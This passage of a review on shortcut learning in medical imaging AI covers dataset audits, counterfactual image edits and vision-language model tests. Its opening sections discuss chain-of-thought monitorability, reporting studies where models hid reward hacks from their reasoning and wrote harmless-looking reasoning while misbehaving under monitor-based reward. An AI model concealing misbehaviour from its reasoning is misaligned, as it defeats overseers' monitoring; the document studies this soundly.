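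A model's control over its reasoning text matters most when it is concealing something. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, according to Ifeng. A radiology rationale is far shorter than that. But the pneumonia model does not need this skill to omit the marker, since it may never have learned to mention one. For ordinary shortcuts, models' growing ability to reach answers without writing out their reasoning is therefore the more worrying trend. AISI's figures come from mathematics, so an equivalent measurement for medical images would be more informative.

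### Training models to disclose

If models omit causes because of how they were trained, different training might make them disclose more. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

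Whether this would bring the marker into the rationale is doubtful. The reward is based on mutual information, which in its simplest form, for a rationale *R* and an answer *A*, is

I(*R*; *A*) = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *R*),

where H again measures uncertainty. If the model describes an opacity whenever it answers "pneumonia", and clear lungs whenever it answers "no pneumonia", then anyone who has read the rationale already knows the answer. H(*A* | *R*) is zero, and the reward for that pattern of answers is as high as it can be, so the model gains nothing by mentioning the marker.

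Measures of reasoning quality can also miss a shortcut. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the text includes all the reasoning the model needed to produce its answer. A rationale that cites the opacity will probably seem complete to a reader, even if the model relied on a shortcut. The paper distinguishes both scores from faithfulness.

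Rewarding disclosure directly is difficult because the developer has to know what the model should have disclosed. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) deals with this by altering the input. One of its three training methods uses prompts with and without an intervention, and applies the training only to the reasoning. For the marker, a developer would first have to discover that swapping it changes the answer, and then removing the shortcut would be better than training the model to disclose it. Training on known cues would be more useful if it also made models disclose shortcuts that nobody had identified. A good test would be to plant a shortcut and leave it out of the disclosure training.

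Training that influences a model's reasoning can also make the reasoning less likely to disclose misbehaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training process could see and influence the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. Barez and colleagues report a similar result from Baker and colleagues. When a monitor's verdict on the reasoning counted towards the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

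Training can make a model's reasoning look sound even if the developer doesn't target the reasoning directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding final answers for looking good can also shape the reasoning, because the same parts of the model often produce both. Medical developers have good reason to reward reports that radiologists like, and radiologists would rate a report poorly if it cited a metal marker as evidence of pneumonia.

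### Do clinicians notice?

A doctor who looks at the film and disagrees with the model could ignore its answer without knowing that it relied on a shortcut. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how well this works in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each was to diagnose two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap as an explanation.

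| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

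With biased models, the estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, although the university's account says the explanations did not help clinicians to recover. Most of the harm remained even though these explanations highlighted the shortcut. A rationale that cites only the lungs gives the clinician even less reason to be suspicious.

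There is less evidence on written explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most studies of doctors working with language models have measured whether the diagnoses were correct but neglected the influence of the explanations. The closest result comes from *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, which gave physicians lists of possible diagnoses from language models. The lists helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased responses removed much of the gain, and adding the model's chain of thought did not restore it. The study shows that a written rationale can fail to protect a reader from a bad answer, although the biased responses did not necessarily come from shortcuts.

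Doctors also defer to wrong suggestions that come with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct to win the readers' trust, so the drop may be larger than in normal practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that visual or written rationales do not consistently reduce this deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

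Some trials use explanations that are easier to reject than a medically sound rationale. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used faulty explanations made by shuffling the factors behind a recommended dose and how much each had contributed. Experts checked that none described a plausible clinical situation, even a rare one, so a careful doctor could in principle spot them by reading. To imitate the pneumonia case, a trial would have to pair wrong diagnoses with accurate descriptions of real findings. Doctors might still catch some of the errors by reading the film themselves, but there would be no error to catch when the shortcut happened to give the right diagnosis.

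## Auditing the data for available shortcuts

An auditor can look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it. This means finding features other than the disease that predict the label, and checking whether a model could detect them in the input. The audit doesn't involve the model's rationale, so a convincing explanation can't mislead the auditor. But a data audit can only show that a shortcut is available. Evidence that models use it requires training a model, as in the subgroup comparisons and retraining experiments described below.

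### Tabulating labels against site and scanner

The simplest procedure is to count how often each label occurs for each site, scanner, view and year. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics, one of which mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs. A table of cancer rates by clinic, camera and presence of a ruler would show that the camera and the ruler could each predict cancer.

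Some associations are harmless. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that diagnoses may vary with patients' age, but the choice of slide scanner should not.

Repeating the count within each site also helps. Suppose hospitals A and B from the pneumonia example each supply 1,000 films, and 300 of A's and 50 of B's show pneumonia. A takes 800 of its films with portable scanners and B takes 100. The table gives two ways the pneumonia cases could be distributed.

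| Films | Pneumonia, scanner reflects only the hospital | Pneumonia, scanner also reflects illness |
|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals, portable | 245 of 900 (27%) | 294 of 900 (33%) |
| Both hospitals, fixed | 105 of 1,100 (10%) | 56 of 1,100 (5%) |
| A, portable | 240 of 800 (30%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |
| A, fixed | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| B, portable | 5 of 100 (5%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
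| B, fixed | 45 of 900 (5%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |

In the middle column, pneumonia is almost three times as common on portable films overall, but within each hospital it is equally common whichever scanner is used. The overall association arises because hospital A has both more pneumonia and more portable scanners. In the right-hand column, pneumonia is 3.5 times as common on portable films within each hospital, as we would expect if staff use portable scanners for the sickest patients.

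The scanner is still an available shortcut in the middle column, since a model trained on all the films could use it to guess the hospital. Giving the two hospitals equal pneumonia rates would remove the association in the middle column, but not the one in the right-hand column.

### Predicting the label without the anatomy

Tables become unwieldy with more than a few attributes, but a partial-input baseline can combine many of them, as the hypothesis-only classifiers did for text. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) built such a baseline for a popular collection of 7,023 brain MRI images. The collection merges three sources, and the images without tumours came from a different source than those with tumours.

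The baseline received only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished images with a tumour from those without at a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.959. The best of nine image networks scored 0.989, and a ResNet-50, a standard network in this field, scored 0.967.

The networks could not have used the file properties directly, because the software first resized every image to the same dimensions. But images from different sources may still differ in brightness, framing and traces of earlier resizing. The baseline shows that source and diagnosis nearly coincide in this collection, so a high score is poor evidence that a network recognises tumours. It doesn't show whether the networks learned to identify the source or the diagnosis.

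The result also depends on which data the auditor uses to test the baseline. Vangala and colleagues applied the same method to a collection of children's chest X-rays. It scored 0.992 when trained and tested on different parts of the training data, but 0.496, about chance, on the official test set. The file properties predicted the label only in the training data, so testing on the official set could reveal that a model relied on them.

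Vangala and colleagues also found that 460 of the brain collection's 1,600 test images had a near-copy in the training data. Removing these raised the networks' balanced accuracy by an average of 0.009. Removing duplicates leaves the link between source and diagnosis in place, so the stable score does not show that the benchmark is sound.

### Predicting the site from the image

A correlation between site and label is a risk only if the model can identify the site. To test this, an auditor trains a classifier to predict the site from the image, as Zech and colleagues did for chest X-rays.

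Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested whether a classifier could identify the source of mammograms from a Canadian screening programme and two public collections. They first cropped every image to the breast, blacked out the background with its labels and markers, and rescaled the brightness. The classifier still identified the source with an average AUC of 0.9998.

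The researchers had also used the public collections to add abnormal cases to the Canadian training data. All the normal images were Canadian, so a model could label every added image correctly by recognizing its source. The additions lowered the AUC on Canadian test images from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, and the researchers suggest that the models had shifted towards detecting the source.

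Another of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. Some test sets also included abnormal cases from the public collections. A model that relied on the source should have ranked those cases above nearly all the normal images. Unless there were very few such cases, the AUC would have been high, but it was only about 0.65. The public collections mostly contain obvious cancers, so the models may instead have learned to detect the wrong kind of abnormality.

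"Site" can also combine several things, and *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) uses it for the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. As controls, the paper runs the same classifiers on the raw image and on the output of an untrained model, which shows how much of the signal was present before training. In *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026), the outline of the head alone identified the site of an MRI scan with a balanced accuracy of 0.73–0.86, so correcting the image contrast would not have hidden the site.

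The same paper shows how an auditor could wrongly conclude that image processing had removed information about the site. A classifier trained on the original images assigned almost every blurred image to a single site, but classifiers trained on processed images identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.87–0.91. The auditor therefore needs to retrain the classifier on the processed images after each attempt to clean them.

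An auditor who suspects a specific property can test for that property alone. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate films with COVID-19 from films without it, that property is an available shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither was a shortcut in any of three collections curated by medical professionals.

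### G-AUDIT: utility and detectability

The riskiest attributes both predict the label and can be detected in the input. G-AUDIT, a method developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration, scores every recorded attribute on both properties. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call the two scores utility and detectability.

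Let *Z* be the attribute and *Y* the label. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(*Z*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *Z*).

In the two-hospital example, 17.5% of the films show pneumonia, which gives an uncertainty of 0.669 bits. Knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty to 0.584 bits, so the utility is 0.085 bits before G-AUDIT rescales the score and corrects it for chance. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.72 on the same films, even though the utility looks small.

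To measure detectability, the auditor trains a network to predict the attribute *Z* from the input and calculates the mutual information I(*Z*; *Ẑ*), where *Ẑ* is the prediction. The auditor splits the data into several parts and predicts the attribute in each part using a network trained on the others, so every image counts towards the score.

The disease can distort this measurement. Since pneumonia is more common at hospital A, a network could predict the hospital from signs of pneumonia. G-AUDIT avoids this by training separate networks on the films with pneumonia and the films without it, so that recognising pneumonia no longer helps predict the hospital.

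Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, showed why this matters. They invented an attribute, assigned it more often to malignant skin lesions than to benign ones, and left the images unchanged. Networks still predicted this invisible attribute well above chance, by recognising malignancy. The researchers then measured the information that the prediction gave about the attribute once the label was known:

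I(*Ẑ*; *Z* | *Y*) = H(*Ẑ* | *Y*) − H(*Ẑ* | *Z*, *Y*).

This measure was indistinguishable from zero, which correctly showed that the attribute was not in the images.

Separating the data by label is a mistake when the input determines the label. Suppose that injury and disease are unrelated but can each cause death. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had the disease, so looking only at deaths creates an association that does not exist in the full data. G-AUDIT does not separate the data in such cases.

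Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public dataset of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of an image file has no medical meaning, but it can reveal the camera or clinic. The networks could predict the original height even though they received every image at the same resolution. Skin colour was fairly detectable but gave almost no information about malignancy in this dataset, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. A model could still be less accurate on darker skin for other reasons, such as having fewer training examples of it.

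A real sign of cancer would also score highly on both measures, so an expert still has to decide which attributes are legitimate.

To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily detectable artificial attribute with a chosen utility to the data. They trained models on the altered data, then tested them on images where the link between the attribute and the label was reversed. When the artificial attribute had the same utility as the riskiest ISIC attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, because at a new clinic the link is more likely to weaken or disappear than to reverse.

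The method also works on text and tables. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. Patients could still have been treated unequally by race or sex, since all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, one of the most detectable attributes was a missing temperature reading, marked in the table with a placeholder. Missing values can become shortcuts because hospitals differ in which measurements they order.

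### Quality control when the records are poor

G-AUDIT depends on recorded attributes, and records are often unreliable. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found that the description attached to their X-ray files gave the projection, such as frontal or lateral, in only 56.5% of cases. In 2.9% of those cases, using the description would have mislabeled a lateral film as frontal.

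Their software, AutoQC, estimates such properties from the image. It standardises brightness, erases text and markers, crops the film and flags unsuitable images for a radiologist. It then produces a report that lets developers compare these results with the recorded metadata.

The study used 21,862 films from 39 centres in seven countries. In tests, AutoQC erased all the annotations from 88.5% of films, and another 8.9% had none to erase. It correctly passed 96.7% of the films that weren't poor quality. It detected only 34.0% of the poor-quality films, mainly because it missed scratches and dead pixels.

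Selby and colleagues also trained a network to recognise frontal films. Its accuracy fell when they erased the text from its test images, so it had been relying partly on the text. Erasing text removes that shortcut, but the mammography classifier could identify the source without any text or markers. An auditor should therefore repeat the site-prediction test on the cleaned films.

### Comparing subgroups

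Once a model exists, an auditor can compare its performance between groups of patients, or between films with and without a suspected shortcut, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with chest drains. These comparisons need the same care about sites.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared race groups in 117 chest X-ray models. The difference in AUC between the best and worst group was statistically significant in 40 models when the hospitals were pooled, but in none within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. All 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so differences between the hospitals could look like differences between races.

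Smaller samples probably explain part of the change. At one hospital, the median gap was 0.060, close to the 0.059 for the pooled data. Even if a model worked equally well for every group, its results for the best and worst groups would differ somewhat by chance. At that hospital, the median gap expected by chance was 0.046. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the chance gap by repeatedly resampling patients, and an auditor should do the same before treating a gap as real.

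Comparing race groups by AUC alone can miss a difference in false-positive rates, because a model can give one group higher scores overall while ranking the patients within each group equally well. At the first hospital, the groups' false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the 117 models, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 films without the finding. At the second, they differed significantly in 54 models, by a median of 6 per 100.

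A shortcut can raise the false alarm rate at one hospital without changing the AUC there. If a model adds three points to the score of every film with hospital A's marker, the ranking of A's films stays the same, and so does the AUC at A. But at a shared threshold, healthy patients at A get more false alarms than similar patients at hospital B. A gap in false alarms does not prove that the model uses the marker, since A's patients may have other conditions that resemble pneumonia.

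### Equalising prevalence and retraining

Researchers can test whether an association in the data affects what models learn by removing it and retraining. Zech and colleagues deliberately made pneumonia rates differ between sites, but an auditor can do the opposite by resampling the X-rays until every site has the same rate.

Balancing the data this way can remove many of the positive cases. In the two-hospital example, reducing A's pneumonia rate to B's 5% means discarding 263 of A's 300 pneumonia films, which leaves 87 across both hospitals. A model trained on so few cases may do worse for that reason alone, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on the same number of films and pneumonia cases, but with the original imbalance between the hospitals. If the balanced model does better on data where the hospital does not predict pneumonia, the imbalance encouraged a shortcut.

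Brown and colleagues created the two kinds of training data in their study of age by resampling. In the biased set, patients with and without the condition differed in age by about a decade. The researchers altered no images and kept the overall disease rate the same.

Retraining provides evidence about whether a model uses the shortcut, but only for models trained in this way, so it can't show what a finished commercial model does. Equalising the hospitals' rates also leaves any association within a hospital intact, such as the one between portable scanners and pneumonia in the right-hand column of the table.

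### What a data audit can miss

An attribute may look harmless on its own but be informative when combined with another. Suppose portable films show more pneumonia than fixed ones at hospital A and less at hospital B, and the effects cancel out in the pooled data. The scanner's utility would then be zero, but a model that recognised both the scanner and the hospital could exploit the pattern. G-AUDIT scores attributes one at a time, so it would miss this unless the auditor combined scanner and hospital into a single attribute.

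Auditors also need access to the data. RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder, has a published list of its training images. Lotfinia and colleagues found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images on that list. If a developer publishes neither the training data nor a list of it, an outsider can't check for overlap or tabulate the labels by hospital.

A data audit can also raise false alarms, because a model may never use an available shortcut. In Srikanth and Rudinger's tests, for example, RoBERTa usually followed the rewritten premise, even though the hypothesis alone had often revealed the original label. Measuring detectability can rule out some harmless attributes. Pavlak and colleagues' method detected the planted change to the images in 32 of 36 trials. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which changed the models' AUC by less than 0.001 on average.

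### Why external validation cannot clear a model

External validation can expose a shortcut that no one recorded, because the shortcut may not correlate with the label at a new site. But the model must not have trained on data from that site. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) points out that ordinary cross-validation on pooled data trains on data from the test scanner in every round, which can hide a model's dependence on the scanner. The paper instead holds out each scanner in turn.

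Public datasets can overlap without their users noticing. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of SARTAJ, a second brain MRI collection, was also in the larger collection they had audited. A developer who trained on the larger collection and tested on SARTAJ would mostly be testing on training images. The networks' balanced accuracy was only 0.030 lower on the non-overlapping SARTAJ images than on the original test set. But SARTAJ was one of the larger collection's three sources, so even these images did not come from a new source.

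A new site also may not break the link, as with chest drains or portable scanners. In the right-hand column of the table, a rule using only scanner type would have an AUC of about 0.60 at either hospital. Its AUC would be about the same at a new hospital with similar patients and scanner use, whereas the AUC of a rule based on hospital A's marker would fall to 0.50.

Performance can also fall at a new site without any shortcut. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* notes that a change in disease prevalence alone can make the old decision threshold unsuitable, even if the model's internal features contain no trace of the scanner.

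An auditor can interpret an external result better after also tabulating the new site's labels by scanner type. If pneumonia is more common on portable films there too, a high overall AUC does little to show whether the model relies on the scanner, so the auditor needs separate AUCs for portable and fixed films.

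## Testing reliance by changing the image

A data audit can show that hospital A's marker predicts pneumonia and that a network could detect it. To find out whether a finished model's answers depend on the marker, an auditor has to change the image and run the model again. This test requires no access to the training data or the model's internals, and it doesn't use the model's rationale. The edit is hard because almost any change to an image alters more than the feature the auditor wants to test.

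### Counterfactual dependence and its controls

An answer depends counterfactually on a feature if *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′), where *f* is the model, *x* is a film and *x*′ is a copy that differs only in that feature. Auditors can use this to test for reliance on both shortcuts and legitimate features. Replacing the marker should not change the answer, and removing the opacity should change it.

Counting changed answers can miss a shortcut, so it is better to record the model's score where possible. In the earlier example, the model adds 3 points for hospital A's marker. Replacing the marker lowers the total by 3 on every film from A, even when the opacity is so obvious that the answer stays the same. For a VLM, the closest equivalent to this score is the probability it gives to "yes" as the first word of its answer. An auditor can usually get this probability from an open model, but often not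 from a commercial one. If a model can recognise hospital A from either the marker or the film's brightness, the auditor has to change both.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, set four requirements for an edit that removes a lesion. The rest of the image and the question must stay the same. The auditor must make the same kind of edit elsewhere in the image, in case the model reacts to traces of editing. A specialist must confirm that the lesion is gone. The result must also hold on unedited images, since those are what the model will receive in use. Most of this applies to swapping a marker too, though confirming that a marker is gone doesn't take a specialist. The auditor can also easily make the opposite edit by putting A's marker on a film from B, which should raise the score if the marker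 is a shortcut.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive films from one source and their negative films from another, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly separated positive from negative films. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks had learned.

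They built a similar dataset from 408 positive films, which others had collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. A standard network trained on these films did well on held-out films from the same sources, but lost half its predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish films also did much worse on the other dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

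The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so network size did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then looked for features that might be responsible. Saliency maps, a form of heatmap, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They also highlighted the edges of the image and arrows left over from published figures. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative films into convincing positives, and vice versa. The generated films had denser or clearer lungs, as they should, but many had also gained or lost a side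 marker, and the brightness at their borders had changed. These changes show which features distinguish the two sets of films, and so which shortcuts are available, but not how much the COVID-19 classifier relies on each one.

To test that, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers lowered the positive film's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280, and raised the negative film's by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. According to the published p-values, none of the random patches lowered the positive film's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative film's more. In another negative film, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57.

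The random patches make this a much stronger test than a swap alone, because they show how far the output moves after an irrelevant change to the film. But these figures come from individual films. They show that a marker could have a huge effect on the network's output, not how many diagnoses it determined, because a change in log odds alters the diagnosis only if it moves the output across the threshold.

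DeGrave and colleagues also argue that some of the half of the performance that survived in Spain came from shortcuts. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative films in both datasets, so a network could have used it in both. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease, which is plausible, but the image edits didn't measure that share.

### Watermarks

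Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, planted shortcuts in chest X-rays. They assigned a symbol to each of five findings and stamped symbols on about 90% of the training X-rays. The symbols matched the findings present on nine in ten stamped X-rays and were those of the absent findings on the rest. One network learned from the labels, while another first learned to match X-rays with their written reports. Both then had some further training on unstamped X-rays from another hospital. The researchers tested both networks on 234 X-rays with the symbols absent, matching the findings, or reversed.

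| Initial training | AUC, no symbols | AUC, matching symbols | AUC, reversed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The two networks looked almost the same on unstamped films. With reversed symbols, the label-trained network ranked nearly every pair of films in the wrong order, so the further training had not removed the shortcut. The report-trained network still relied on the symbols, but less, probably because the reports never mentioned them. This test was easy because the symbols were a stronger and more visible cue than most real shortcuts.

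### Swapping in another patient's film

Researchers can also replace the whole film, which avoids traces of editing. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most about whether a finding was present. Five were VLMs, two were language models that received no image, and one was a simple classifier that used image features from RAD-DINO and received no text.

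For the questions about findings, the researchers replaced each film with another patient's film. In one version, the new film had the opposite label for the finding, and in the other it had the same label. They counted how many of a system's originally correct answers changed. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that changed when the label changed. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stayed the same when the label stayed the same. A system may change its answer simply because the image is different, so they subtracted those changes:

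difference = OFR − (1 − UAR).

Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label was reversed, but it also changed 13.6% when the label stayed the same. Only the difference of 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.0 to 3.9) can be attributed to the label, so the 15.0% alone is not good evidence that the model used the film.

| System | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Difference |
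|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

(Gemma's difference isn't exactly the first figure minus the second, because it covers only the questions that Gemma answered under both swaps.)

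LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question whatever the film showed. The top four systems in the table did use the image, but after a swap to a film with the opposite label, they kept between 40% and 52% of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

The difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement films, because an answer is correct for the new film if it changes when the label changes or stays the same when the label does. This makes it a measure of accuracy. It reliably identifies a system that ignores the image, because a system that always gives the same answer scores zero. But a model that diagnosed pneumothorax from chest drains would score well, because the films with a pneumothorax would more often show a drain.

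The researchers matched the replacement films only on the finding in question, so the films could also differ in view, devices and other diseases. When they used only replacements with the same view as the original, the four systems that used images still had differences of 16.1 to 33.5 points. View therefore can't explain the whole result, but devices might explain some of it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses a stricter replacement, an image that looks similar to the original but has a different correct answer, and scores the models' reasoning as well as their answers.

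Replacing the image with another is more informative than removing it. When a photograph of a cat replaced every film, the three VLMs that used images gave only "no" answers to questions about findings. Their accuracy on those answers then depended only on how often "no" was correct.

### Blacking out the finding

For 452 of the questions, radiologists had drawn a box around the evidence. The researchers blacked out the box and, separately, a control region of the same size, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. MedGemma changed 33.5% of its correct answers when the evidence was hidden and 15.3% when the control region was hidden. Qwen changed 17.5% and 13.5%, so most of its apparent dependence on the evidence was an effect of blacking out part of the image, regardless of what was hidden. If a disease affects both lungs, the mirrored region can also contain evidence, so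 the control may overcorrect.

The RAD-DINO classifier followed the label most closely in the swaps, but it changed only 6.3% of its correct answers when the evidence was hidden. It may have been using a shortcut outside the hidden rectangle, or legitimate signs there, since a disease often affects more of the film than one rectangle covers. Its swap results may also be slightly inflated, because its training data included most of the replacement films.

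For comparison, two radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half with the finding present, and got 86.0% and 82.0% right. The eight systems got 50.0% to 73.0% right. When the boxed area was blacked out, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the answers they had gotten right, and the other changed 13.3%. The three VLMs that used images changed 20.5% to 27.7% on the same films. One radiologist judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding. Keeping an answer after the boxed area is hidden is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, unless an expert confirms that no legitimate evidence for the answer remains visible.

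### When the text contradicts the image

In practice, a VLM often receives an X-ray together with text about the patient. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight VLMs 1,000 chest X-rays with text and asked whether each case was normal or abnormal. They then created conflicts by replacing either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite label.

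| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Film and matching text | 0.83 |
| Text only | 0.83 |
| Film only | 0.67 |
| Film with conflicting text | 0.18 |
| Text with conflicting film | 0.82 |

Restrepo and colleagues conclude that changing the text does far more damage than changing the image, but the last two rows report the same finding scored in two ways. In both, GPT-5 received a normal film with abnormal text or the reverse. The researchers counted the film's label as correct when they had replaced the text, and the text's label as correct when they had replaced the film. GPT-5 followed the text in about 82% of conflicts either way, so it scored 0.18 when the text was replaced and 0.82 when the film was. The other models show the same pattern. MedGemma, for example, scored 0.28 and 0.72.

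Whether it was wrong to follow the text depends on where the labels came from. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* explains that software extracted this collection's labels from the radiologists' reports. Restrepo and colleagues sometimes describe the text they supplied as the report and sometimes as the patient's clinical history. If it was the report, it contained the statements that produced the label, and a model that followed it was using the best evidence available. This is fairly likely, because accuracy from text alone was 0.83 and a short history would seldom reveal so much. GPT-5 was also right only 67% of the time from the film alone, so it was reasonable for it to rely on a radiologist's description over its own reading.

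The models' response to instructions is harder to defend. Prompting them to give the image priority over the report made no meaningful difference, so a hospital that wanted a second opinion on the film would mostly have received the report's conclusions again.

In another experiment, the researchers added up to five invented earlier reports that were mostly useless as evidence, since four were about other parts of the body, such as a knee or a wrist. They made the reports normal when the current film was abnormal, and vice versa. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84, while that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 0.79 to 0.66. This suggests that irrelevant diagnoses influenced LLaVA's answers, though it may also handle long inputs poorly.

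### Removing the lungs, or everything else

If a network can still detect a lung disease with the lungs removed from the film, the remaining image must contain information about the label. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 films from PadChest, the Spanish collection that also supplied negatives for the COVID-19 study. When they trained and tested networks on films with a black box over the lungs, the AUC was at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the view of the film had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were using information beyond those three facts.

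Training a network on films without the lungs only shows that shortcuts are available. To test whether networks use them, the researchers gave altered films to networks trained on complete ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better on films without the lungs than on films that showed only the lungs. When only the exact outline of the lungs was visible, performance on three of the conditions was close to chance or below it.

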